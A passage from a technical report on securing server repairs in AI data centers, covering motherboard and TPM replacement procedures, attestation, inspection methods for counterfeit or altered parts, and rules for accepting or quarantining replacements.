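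Broadcom's procedure also puts the recovery key at risk, because the administrator types it into a server whose new board nobody has checked. Altered firmware on that board could record the key. VMware acknowledges that the key is temporarily in an "untrusted environment" and suggests restarting the server or changing the key afterwards. That would help if the board is good, but a bad board may already have copied the key and the settings it unlocks. The key also works if staff move the drive to a different server, so anyone who has both can read those settings.

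Administrators who didn't save the recovery key have to remove the server from the system, reinstall ESXi and add the server again, according to Broadcom's *Rebuild a failed ESX host in VCF*. Reinstalling may be the better method for many AI servers even when the key is available. If the drives hold only software and copies of data that exist elsewhere, staff can check the board, then reinstall everything and issue new passwords.

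VMware used to offer a stricter system called vSphere Trust Authority. By default, it accepted any TPM with a certificate from an approved authority, but administrators could limit it to individual endorsement keys they had imported. VMware's instructions have the administrator export the key from the server itself, which is no safer than vCenter's method if it happens after the repair. An operator could make this safer by exporting the key while the spare board was in the test machine. According to VMware, a server received encryption keys only after it passed attestation, so a rejected board got no secrets from this service.

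The settings for that option became obsolete in version 8.0.3 and no longer work in version 9.0, according to Broadcom's *Vcenter Trusted Infrastructure Trust Authority Clusters Attestation Tpm2 Settings APIs*. An operator that upgrades to version 9 has to compare endorsement keys with its own records outside vCenter.

### HPE's two-part servers

Some of HPE's Gen12 servers split the motherboard's usual functions between two modules. The main board holds the processors, and a smaller management module holds iLO, HPE's management controller. A process HPE calls binding lets each module identify the other, so the server can detect an unauthorized replacement of the main board. Secretly swapping only that board should therefore cause a failure.

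After an authorized replacement, an administrator has to bind the modules again. HPE's *Security management of DC-SCM* lists the steps. The administrator's account needs both the administrator role and a special recovery privilege. The administrator sends the management controller a command to bind the main board, checks that the board's verification status is "Success", and then turns the server's power off and on.

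The command has no content, so the administrator doesn't specify which board the controller should bind. HPE doesn't explain what "Success" means. The controller may have checked a certificate that HPE signed for the new board, or it may only have confirmed that the two modules now share a key. The result appears in the same part of the controller's interface as the SPDM results for network cards, which is weak evidence of some kind of cryptographic check. Operators should ask HPE whether the controller would refuse to bind a board without a valid HPE certificate. Until HPE answers, they should assume it would bind any working board.

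HPE's instructions also conflict on whether a new main board requires a new management module. *Security management of DC-SCM* states that it does. In a notice revised in July 2025 and copied in BugZero's Operational Defect Database, HPE tells the customer to keep the existing management module and bind the new board to it. Keeping the old module is better for security if it still works, because the verifier may already have its key. Replacing both at once leaves neither able to authenticate the other.

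Binding also requires the controller's login details, which HPE prints on a tag attached to the management module. Anyone who handles a new module on its way to the rack can read the tag. The operator should change the password before connecting the server to a network, and should give a temporary account to any engineer who has to do the binding.

If nobody can find the login details during the visit, an HPE engineer may replace the main board and leave instructions for binding it later. The server should stay out of service until somebody binds the board. On some models, the first start after replacing either module can take about 30 minutes, according to another notice in the Operational Defect Database. A technician who doesn't know this could mistake a working board for a dead one and replace it.

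### Old serial numbers on new boards

Manufacturers want a repaired server to keep its serial number, because warranties, licenses and management software depend on it. The number identifies the whole server, but the server usually reads it from the motherboard, so somebody has to enter the old number on the new board.

HPE's *Replace the system board on a server that has a server profile* tells the technician to open the startup menu and set the serial number and product ID to the old board's values, which are on the server's tag. HPE's management software then recognizes the server as the same one. Lenovo's *System board replacement (trained technician only)* also requires the technician to update the machine type and serial number. On some Dell servers, the technician doesn't have to type the serial number, because a separate memory chip stores a backup and the startup firmware offers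 to restore it to the new board.

Lenovo's management software also uses a longer identifier, the UUID. Lenovo's *Cannot recover connectivity of a managed server after replacing the system board* tells staff to copy the old UUID to the new board. If the server won't run, they can get it from Lenovo support by giving the machine type and serial number on the server's label. The management software then downloads whatever certificate the server presents and trusts it in place of the old one. This is trust on first use again, with the added problem that the server appears under its old name.

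A matching serial number therefore shows only that somebody entered or restored it. It is no evidence that the board came from the manufacturer, because a technician installing a substituted board would follow the same instructions. A mismatch most likely means that an honest technician forgot a step.

Operators should record the server's number and the motherboard's number separately. After the repair, the server's number should be unchanged, and the motherboard's should match the spare on the work order. Intel's supply chain tool compares the serial number of the TPM's endorsement key with the numbers of the system and the motherboard. This is a better check than the server's number alone, but it needs a new certificate after the repair, and somebody may be able to copy the motherboard's number too.

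### Replacing a processor

Replacing the processor doesn't change the TPM or the server's serial number. The change matters most to customers who rent protected virtual machines and rely on the processor's signed reports. AMD and Intel handle processor identity differently, which affects what a customer can see after a repair.

Each AMD server processor derives a signing key from its own unique secret and its firmware version, and AMD certifies the key in a VCEK certificate. A firmware update therefore changes the key even though the chip is the same. Reports signed with this key can also include a chip identifier that doesn't change with updates, so a verifier should track that identifier to detect replacements. However, the company that runs the server can leave the identifier out.

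Intel's SGX protects individual programs from the rest of the server, and its TDX protects whole virtual machines. If a server has several processors, they must share keys for SGX or TDX to work. They create random keys when they first start together and keep encrypted copies in memory on the motherboard. The operator registers the server with Intel, which certifies it as one platform. A board designed for two processors may use this system even if only one is installed.

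If a technician replaces one of two processors, the new one doesn't have the shared keys. The server creates a request, which the operator's software sends to Intel. Intel confirms that the new processor is genuine and returns a certificate. After a restart, the remaining processor checks that certificate before sharing the keys. This is a good way to handle a replacement because the new processor can get the keys only from one already in the server, and only with Intel's approval. However, Intel's approval doesn't show that the new processor is the one on the operator's work order.

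Replacing the motherboard is more disruptive on an Intel server, because the old board holds the encrypted copies of the keys. The processors create new keys, and the server has to register as a new platform. Software can't read data that it locked with the old keys unless somebody saved the encrypted copies of those keys. Before a planned replacement, staff should save that data under a different key.

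| Repair | TPM's endorsement key | Server's serial number | AMD chip identifier | Intel multi-processor platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New motherboard, same processors | New, unless the TPM moves to the new board | Same, once somebody enters it | Same | New |
| One of two processors replaced | Same | Same | New for that chip | Same, after Intel approves the new chip |
| TPM replaced on its own | New | Same | Same | Same |

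### What a cloud customer can learn from a list of chips

Some attacks on protected virtual machines require physical access to the server, so a customer may want to know that the machine is in a proper data center. One way to check is to keep a list of processors that a trusted party has seen in an approved building, and accept signed reports only from those processors.

Such a list can show that a processor has changed, but not why. An AMD identifier that isn't on the list could belong to a replacement processor in the same server, or to a different server in the same building or elsewhere. A provider with 10,000 processors that replaces 1% a year would have about 100 new identifiers annually, or about two a week. If the provider updates the list slowly, customers will get used to making exceptions.

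The list can also miss a large repair. If a technician moves an AMD processor to a new motherboard, the customer sees the same identifier even though the management controller, the TPM and the memory connections are new. The Battering RAM attack tampers with those memory connections. On an Intel server with several processors, the same repair should produce a new platform identity, so the customer would at least know to ask about the repair.

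Providers should publish a signed, dated notice of each replacement that gives the old identifier, the new one and the reason. They should also remove the old processor from the list as soon as it leaves the building. Otherwise, someone could buy the used chip, put it in a server they control and produce reports that customers accept. Prompt removal also limits the damage if someone extracts a retired chip's key.

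A customer still has to trust whoever saw the new processor in the building. If the provider adds its own replacements to the list, the customer has little more than the provider's word. Having an independent witness at every repair would be expensive, but a witness could inspect a random sample of repairs and compare them with the notices.

### Dell's patent

*Secure motherboard replacement system and method* (2025), a Dell patent, describes a way to prepare a replacement motherboard for one particular server. When the customer asks for a new board, Dell looks up the server's inventory certificate, creates a new version that links the old board with the replacement, and stores it in protected memory on the replacement. Dell also sets a flag that forces a check when the server first starts.

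After the repair, the startup firmware lists the parts it finds and sends the list to the management controller, which compares it with the inventory in the certificate. If a part differs, the controller checks Dell's online records for a delta certificate that explains the difference. If there is none, the server can halt startup, raise an alert, write to a secure log or run at reduced speed. If everything matches, the controller turns off the flag and the customer can upload a replacement certificate for later checks.

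This would catch a board fitted in the wrong server, and a network card or GPU swapped while the server is waiting for its new board. Dell reasonably worries that a server may run for some time before its new certificate is ready. Checking the inventory at the first start would shorten that gap.

The check runs on the new board, so if somebody altered the board's firmware or management controller on the way, the board could skip the comparison and report success. The patent mentions verifying the board's authenticity but gives far more detail about checking the other parts. A separate verifier should compare the new board's key with one that Dell sent by another route.

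Preparing each board for one server also conflicts with keeping a shared stock of spares. Dell would have to know the destination before shipping, so the operator couldn't choose a board at random when a server breaks. Anyone who could read the certificate in the delivery would learn which server the board was for. The operator could avoid both problems by choosing a board first and then having Dell supply the certificate. The patent shows that Dell has considered the problem, but it isn't evidence that Dell sells a product that works this way.

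### A safer order of work

The procedures from VMware, HPE and Lenovo are designed to get a server working again. An operator can make them safer by keeping most of the steps but changing their order, so that the new board gets no secrets or approval until somebody has checked its identity against an outside record.

Before the visit, the operator should get from the maker the new board's own serial number, the TPM's endorsement key or a fingerprint of it, and the management controller's certificate if it has one. The maker could supply these in a signed file or on a customer website, but not on paper in the same box as the board. Version 1.1 of the platform certificate profile lets a component have its own certificate, so a maker could also issue one for a spare motherboard. If the maker won't provide any of this, the next best source is the operator's spares register, where staff recorded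 the endorsement key during the arrival tests.

Staff should first start the server with its normal drives and the working network disconnected. They can use a small test system on a read-only drive. This lets them read the endorsement key before anyone types in the recovery key, which avoids the main problem with Broadcom's procedure. The verifier should make the TPM prove that it has the endorsement key, and software should compare the whole key with the expected one, because people tend to check only the first and last few characters. Staff should also measure the startup firmware, install the approved version, and check the keys of the GPUs and other parts that moved to the new board.

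If the key doesn't match, the server should stay isolated while staff contact the maker. The maker may have sent the details of a different board, which is an innocent and probably common mistake. But staff should correct the expected value only when the maker independently confirms the new one, and should never copy it from the board.

Two people other than the engineer who fitted the replacement should then approve it, each checking a different record. One could compare the key with the maker's message, and the other could confirm that the storeroom issued that board for that ticket. If each person approves one bad board in 20, and their mistakes are independent, both will approve only one in 400. If the second person just trusts the first, the rate stays close to one in 20. The software that enrolls boards should require both approvals, since an administrator with access to vCenter's database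 could otherwise enroll a board alone.

After the approvals, staff can enter the old serial number and, on an HPE server, bind the modules. If the server runs ESXi, it won't start from its own drive until staff enter the recovery key or reinstall ESXi. vCenter can then record the new endorsement key, and if staff used the recovery key, they lock the server's settings to the new TPM. The manufacturer or the operator's signing service issues the new base certificate, and the verifier stops accepting the old TPM. Because some of these steps change the firmware settings that the TPM measures, the server should then restart and pass a normal attestation.

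Only then should the server get its remaining secrets back, including the keys for its data drives and the passwords and certificates for other systems. Staff should replace these secrets where they can, since the old ones may still be on the removed board. If they used the old recovery key, they should change it as soon as the server has passed attestation.

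## Deciding whether to accept a replacement part

By the end of a repair, an operator may have a serial number, a signed reply from a chip, some photographs and a day of test results, which may conflict. Whoever decides whether to put the new part into service needs to know which substitutions each check could have caught and how often each check is wrong.

### What each check can catch

| Check | Counterfeit part | Altered genuine part | Concealed history |
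|---|---|---|---|
| Serial number, confirmed with the maker | Usually, unless somebody copied a plausible number | No | Often, if the maker shares sales and repair records |
| Maker's certificate, with a signed challenge | Yes, unless the board carries a genuine chip | Only if altered firmware changes the key | No |
| Advance registration | Only if it arrived after registration | Only if somebody swapped the whole part after registration | Only if it arrived after registration |
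| Firmware measurement | Often | Altered firmware, but not added hardware | Rarely |
| Performance test | Dead, slow or relabeled parts | Rarely | Only heavy wear |
| Visual inspection | Often | Added parts that are in view | Sometimes, from scratches or fresh solder |
| X-ray | Often | Added parts that are out of view, but not firmware | Rarely |
| Electrical measurement | Often | Many added parts | Sometimes |

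A second check may add nothing if it relies on the same evidence as the first. The certificate and the firmware measurement both come from the same chip, so a genuine GPU on an altered board passes both. Confirming the serial number with the maker and X-raying the part rely on almost entirely different evidence, so passing both gives the operator two separate reasons to trust the part.

### Comparing a board with a good one

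Inspectors compare the new board with a reference, either a known good board or the maker's drawings and parts list. One good board isn't enough, because genuine boards of the same model differ slightly. If the reference boards came in the same delivery as the suspect one, they may all have the same alteration, so the operator should collect references from several deliveries. Large customers are more likely to get drawings from the maker.

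*The Big Hack Explained* (Mehta, Lu and colleagues, 2020) estimates that taking an inspection image requires seconds with a camera, minutes with a microscope and hours with an X-ray machine. X-rays can reveal a part hidden between the layers of a board, but the images are distorted where dense and light materials meet. On a GPU board, the heat sink blocks the camera's view of the area most worth inspecting, and removing it takes time and may damage the board.

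Software can now check a board by comparing photographs. *Secure Hardware Assurance Using Visual AI and Deep Learning on AOI Imaging* (Weiss, 2025) describes a system that learns from 20 to 100 reference boards where each component belongs and what it looks like. It analyzes a board in under a second, with false alarms below 0.5% and misses below 1%. It found a chip soldered on top of another and a wire added between two points. However, Weiss works for Cybord, a company in this business, and doesn't say how many altered boards the rates are based on. The software identified components correctly 96% of the time on clean boards, but only 78% of the time on dirty scrap boards, so refurbished boards should be clean before they are photographed.

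Few error rates have been published for X-ray inspection of altered server boards. Researchers are still working on the method. For example, Sarkar, Maitra and colleagues' *TREX-F* (2025) covers X-ray fingerprints for detecting counterfeit boards. *Lurking in the Shadows* (2025) covers the difficulty of using X-rays to find sabotaged wiring inside advanced chip packages, like those in modern GPUs. Some sabotage doesn't add anything to the board. According to *Surveying GenAI-based Automation in Printed Circuit Board Design and Test* (2026), changing the cross-section of a copper track can make it age faster, and the change in its resistance may be too small for an inspection to detect.

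Electrical tests can also reveal an added or replaced chip, because nearly every chip on a board is connected to the board's power wiring and changing one alters how that wiring responds to signals of different frequencies. *PDNPulse* (Zhu, Shan and colleagues, 2022) measured these responses by touching probes to boards that were switched off, then compared them with those of good boards. The test detected all five hobbyist boards to which the researchers had added hidden chips and all three counterfeit Intel network cards, with no false alarms. The network card test also worked through the motherboard slot that the card was plugged into.

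These samples are small. A test that caught only 37% of counterfeits would still catch three out of three about one time in 20. On one type of board, the method also found that two genuine examples whose main chips were made 12 weeks apart differed more from each other than a genuine board did from one with a recycled chip. Zhu and colleagues recommend keeping references from each production batch. They also simulated hiding an extra chip among capacitors. Measuring at a single point elsewhere on the board was hardly better than guessing, but measuring between points on either side of the chip worked much better. A GPU board has many capacitors, so an operator would need to measure at several points.

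An operator without known-good boards to compare against may be able to use the design files instead. Saadat Safa, Schaumont and Tajik (2024), in *Parasitic Circus*, simulated a board's electrical response from its design and measured how far the real board differed from it. For a design with five capacitors, the difference was 21 for a correct board and 60 for one with two extra capacitors. But a correct board with nine capacitors scored 212. A limit that suits one design would therefore reject good boards of another, so staff would have to set a separate limit for each model. They would also need to know roughly how the real components differ from ideal ones, which even the companies that sell them may not know exactly.

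Altered firmware can show up in a chip's power use. Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, put altered firmware on a small control chip and recorded the power it drew while encrypting data. They had trained a neural network only on recordings of the original firmware. With the alarm threshold set to give 1% false alarms, the network flagged 93.2% of recordings of firmware with four changes. This fell to 53% for firmware whose only change was one wrong bit in the output. The network flagged none of the 1,000 recordings of firmware with a hidden command, because the test never ran that command. All the recordings came from one chip in one session, so the study doesn't show how well the threshold would work on another chip of the same model.

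Used chips sold as new are the most difficult kind of counterfeit to detect, according to Williams, Lind and colleagues (2020) in *Silicon Dating*. Their test switches a chip on and reads the pattern of ones and zeros that its memory starts with, which changes as the chip ages. It identified used chips with 84.1% accuracy, or 92.0% when the researchers knew what software the chip had been running. They tested small control chips, so the results are promising for parts like a power supply's processor, but they aren't evidence that the test would work on a GPU.

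A fully thorough inspection is impractical for routine repairs. According to Securing Hardware's *Do I Have a Hardware Implant?*, a guide by a hardware security trainer, a server motherboard has roughly ten components with firmware, a hundred active chips and a thousand simpler parts. Inspectors would have to remove and examine all of them, which would cost six or perhaps seven figures and leave the board unusable.

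### The chance that a part which passed is substituted

Suppose a share p of replacement parts are substituted, a substituted part passes the checks with probability m, and a good part fails them with probability f. The chance that a part which passed is substituted is then

pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f))

The top line is the share of all parts that are substituted and pass, and the bottom line is the share of all parts that pass, substituted or not. The table uses illustrative figures of 3,000 replacements a year, a miss rate m of 20% and a false-alarm rate f of 1%.

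| Share substituted (p) | Substituted parts that pass | False alarms | Chance that a part which passed is substituted | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 30 | 1 in 490 | 45% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.6 | 30 | 1 in 4,900 | 7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.06 | 30 | 1 in 49,000 | 0.8% |

A part that passes the check is about five times less likely to have been substituted than one that hasn't been checked, whatever the initial share of substituted parts, because only one substituted part in five gets through. If a check can't catch a certain kind of substitution, m is 100% for that kind and passing is no evidence against it. For example, a stolen GPU with its original firmware passes a certificate check.

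The number of false alarms hardly changes as substitution becomes rarer, while the number of real ones falls toward zero. At 1 in 1,000, staff investigate about 32 alarms a year and find two or three substituted parts. At 1 in 10,000, they could investigate 30 alarms every year for four years and find only one substituted part, and by then they may well have stopped taking alarms seriously.

This happened in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a study in which researchers made small changes to the designs of four chips and a second team tried to find them by comparing electron microscope images with the original design files. The second team's software found 37 of the 40 changes, according to *Researchers Spot Silicon-Level Hardware Trojans in Chips*, a news report about the study. It also raised 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million tiny circuit elements. That false-alarm rate, about 0.03%,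 is excellent, but 93% of the alarms were still false.

The remedy is a second test whose errors have different causes. In the middle row of the table, 7% of alarms are real. If staff give each flagged part another test with the same error rates, and the two tests' mistakes are independent, a part that fails both has an 86% chance of having been substituted. Repeating the first test doesn't have this effect if the same cause, such as an outdated reference board, would trigger a false alarm both times.

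Requiring a part to fail both tests before anyone acts would let 36% of substituted parts through instead of 20%. So one failure should be enough to hold a part, and the second test should help staff decide what to do with it.

An operator can learn its false-alarm rate from a few months of repairs. To estimate the miss rate, it can have someone mix altered boards in with good ones without telling the inspectors. If the inspectors catch all of 14 such boards, the miss rate for that kind of alteration is probably below 20%. The share of substituted parts is much harder to measure, so it's better to try several values, as in the table, than to argue about one.

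### How many parts to inspect

Because X-rays and electrical tests take time, most operators would inspect only a sample of their replacement parts. Suppose, again for illustration, that staff inspect 10% of parts at random and that an inspection finds 80% of the substituted ones. They then have an 8% chance of catching any particular substituted part, and if k such parts arrive, the chance of catching at least one is

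1 − 0.92ᵏ

| Substituted parts (k) | Chance of catching at least one | Share to inspect for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | Not possible |
| 3 | 22% | 79% |
| 10 | 57% | 32% |
| 50 | 98% | 7% |

Sampling therefore works well against bulk substitution. If a seller passes off 50 worn boards as new in a year, inspectors are almost certain to catch at least one. But they will find only about four of the 50, and most of the others will already be in servers. Sampling is useful mainly because an operator who finds one worn board knows to look for the rest.

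The 98% also assumes that the chance of detecting an alteration is independent for each part. Parts from one workshop may all have the same alteration, and if the test can't detect it in one, it won't detect it in any of them. Thummala and colleagues' test missed the hidden command all 1,000 times. If the 80% means that inspectors recognize four kinds of alteration out of five but never the fifth, the chance of catching at least one of 50 identically altered parts is about 80%, not 98%. Using two different tests on the sample would help more than enlarging the sample.

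Random sampling is close to useless against a targeted attacker who alters only one to three parts. An operator with 3,000 replacements a year would have to inspect about 2,370 of them, instead of 300, to have a 95% chance of catching at least one of three altered parts. If only one part is altered, even inspecting every replacement gives only an 80% chance of catching it.

The operator can make better use of the same 300 inspections by first deciding which servers matter most. If 5% of repairs are on those servers, inspecting every part that goes into them takes 150 inspections, and staff can spread the other 150 at random over the remaining repairs. An altered part meant for one of the important servers then has an 80% chance of being found, ten times as high as before. The operator is still as likely to detect bulk substitution, provided software assigns spares to servers at random, because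 a bulk seller's parts are as likely to end up in the important servers as anywhere else.

Staff should do these inspections after the work order has assigned a spare but before anyone installs it. This can delay the repair by several hours, which is probably worth it for a server that holds a company's most valuable model. For the other 95% of servers, staff will have to rely mainly on the quick checks done on every part, such as comparing its key with the spares register.

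### Rules for accepting, quarantining or rejecting a part

An operator should write its rules down before there is a broken server waiting, because under pressure people find reasons to accept.

| What the checks found | Decision |
|---|---|
| The key matches a record from outside the machine, the firmware is an approved version, and the tests are normal | Accept |
| The part has no key, but its serial number, seal and photographs match and the tests are normal | Accept, after physical inspection if it is for an important server |
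| A required check didn't run or gave no result | Quarantine |
| One check failed and nobody has explained why | Quarantine |
| The maker confirms that the part is stolen, or older or more heavily used than the seller claimed | Reject |
| The part should have a certified key and repeatedly fails to prove it, even with up-to-date software | Reject |
| The part contains hardware or firmware that the maker can't explain | Reject |
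| The part is still in quarantine after a fixed period, such as 30 days | Reject |

The rule about missing results matters because a missing result can be mistaken for a good one, as on an HPE server with its component check turned off.

Staff quarantine a suspect part by sealing it in a bag and keeping it in a locked room, away from good spares and ordinary failed parts. They repair the server with another spare so that nobody has a reason to hurry the investigation. If the suspect part has already run in the server, the server stays out of service until staff have checked the firmware of its other parts and replaced any passwords or keys the suspect part could have reached.

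An operator can refuse a part without proving that it is malicious. Proof could cost at least ten times as much as the part. The deadline in the last row keeps the quarantine room from filling up with boards that nobody has time to investigate. But rejecting every part at the first alarm would waste up to $900,000 a year, assuming 30 false alarms a year and an illustrative price of $30,000 per board, so a second test is usually worth doing first.

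The reason for rejecting a part determines what the operator should do with it. The operator can return a worn board that was sold as new for a refund, with a written request that the seller not restock it. If staff suspect that somebody altered a part, the operator should keep it, even if that means paying for it, because returning it would give the best evidence to a company that may be involved.

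### Telling poor records from a substitution

Most mismatches will come from mistakes, so staff should look for those first. Securing Hardware advises anyone who finds something odd on a board to rule out engineering and business reasons before suspecting malice, because drawings go out of date, makers fix errors on boards, and they switch between interchangeable chips when prices change. The next explanation to consider is ordinary profit, such as a chip added to make a counterfeit pass a check.

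Saadat Safa and colleagues point out that a board can differ from its reference without anyone having tampered with it, and published tests include examples. Weiss's software flagged a component that the records listed as a Panasonic part but that Vishay had made. A supplier had mislabeled it. Zhu and colleagues could distinguish new PC motherboards of the same model by production line, because the two lines used different transistors.

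The explanation for a mismatch should come from evidence that predates it, or from somebody who had no part in the repair. If the work order lists spare 221 but the server contains spare 212, and the storeroom's log shows that 212 left the shelf that morning, somebody probably typed the number wrong. If the only evidence is the engineer's memory of picking up a different box, the part should stay in quarantine, even though the engineer may well be telling the truth.

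| More likely a mistake in the records | More likely a substitution |
|---|---|
| The part is another registered spare of the same model | The part is in no record at all |
| Two digits are swapped, or two tickets have each other's parts | The same serial number appears on two parts |
| The maker has a dated notice of the design change | The maker doesn't recognize the difference |
| Only one check failed | Checks that don't depend on each other failed |
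| The missing spare turns up where the log places it | The spare from the work order has disappeared |

Ruling out innocent explanations also makes the remaining mismatches more likely to be substitutions. Suppose that in a year 30 mismatches come from poor records and three from substituted parts. A new mismatch then has a 9% chance of being a substitution. If checking the stock register and the other open tickets explains 27 of the 30 record errors, six mismatches remain, and half of them are substitutions. Staff therefore need not be alarmed by a new mismatch, but they should be quite worried if it is still unexplained after a day.

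An operator that has many mismatches should fix its records before it buys an X-ray machine. If better scanning at the storeroom door cut the 30 mistakes to five, a new alarm would have a 38% chance of being real, even with the same tests.

### Evidence to keep

When a part fails a check, staff should save the result before they restart anything, since altered firmware could erase itself. The file should include:

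- the device's signed reply and the random number it answered, so that somebody else can check the signature later
- a copy of the firmware, if staff can read it without changing it
- photographs of the part, its label, its seal and its packaging
- the work order, delivery tracking and door logs
- the reference that staff compared the part with, and the version of the test software
- the decision, the reasons for it and the names of the people who made it

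The operator should also keep most of this for accepted parts, for as long as the server is in use. The photographs become references for later deliveries, so a large operator can, at almost no extra cost, build up the 20 to 100 examples that software like Weiss's needs.

### When to suspect the whole batch

One confirmed substitution is enough reason to stop issuing parts from the same source. Staff should then use the register to find the ones already installed, and inspect all the parts, both in stock and installed, starting with those in the most important servers. These inspections should be more accurate than the first because the inspectors now know what to look for.

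An operator needs a threshold for how many unconfirmed alarms justify holding a delivery. If the false-alarm rate is 1%, a delivery of 50 good boards would produce two or more alarms about 9% of the time and three or more about 1.4% of the time. With a threshold of three alarms, an operator that receives 60 such deliveries a year would hold about one good delivery a year, which seems acceptable. With a threshold of two, it would hold five or six.

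These figures assume that false alarms are unrelated, but a change at the factory can set off an alarm for every board in a delivery. If 40 boards out of 50 fail in the same way, a new production line is a more likely explanation than 40 separate attacks. The whole delivery could also be counterfeit, so the boards should stay on the shelf until the maker confirms the change and recognizes a sample of the serial numbers as its own.

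A bad batch may share an installer or a refurbishing workshop rather than a delivery. If one engineer fitted all the bad parts but they came from different suppliers, the operator should recheck that engineer's other repairs. If the bad parts all passed through one workshop, the operator should hold every part from that workshop, whichever distributor sold it. Staff can find these patterns only if each part's entry lists its supplier, delivery, workshop, storeroom and installer. They should compare the entries after every confirmed case, including cases that look like petty fraud.
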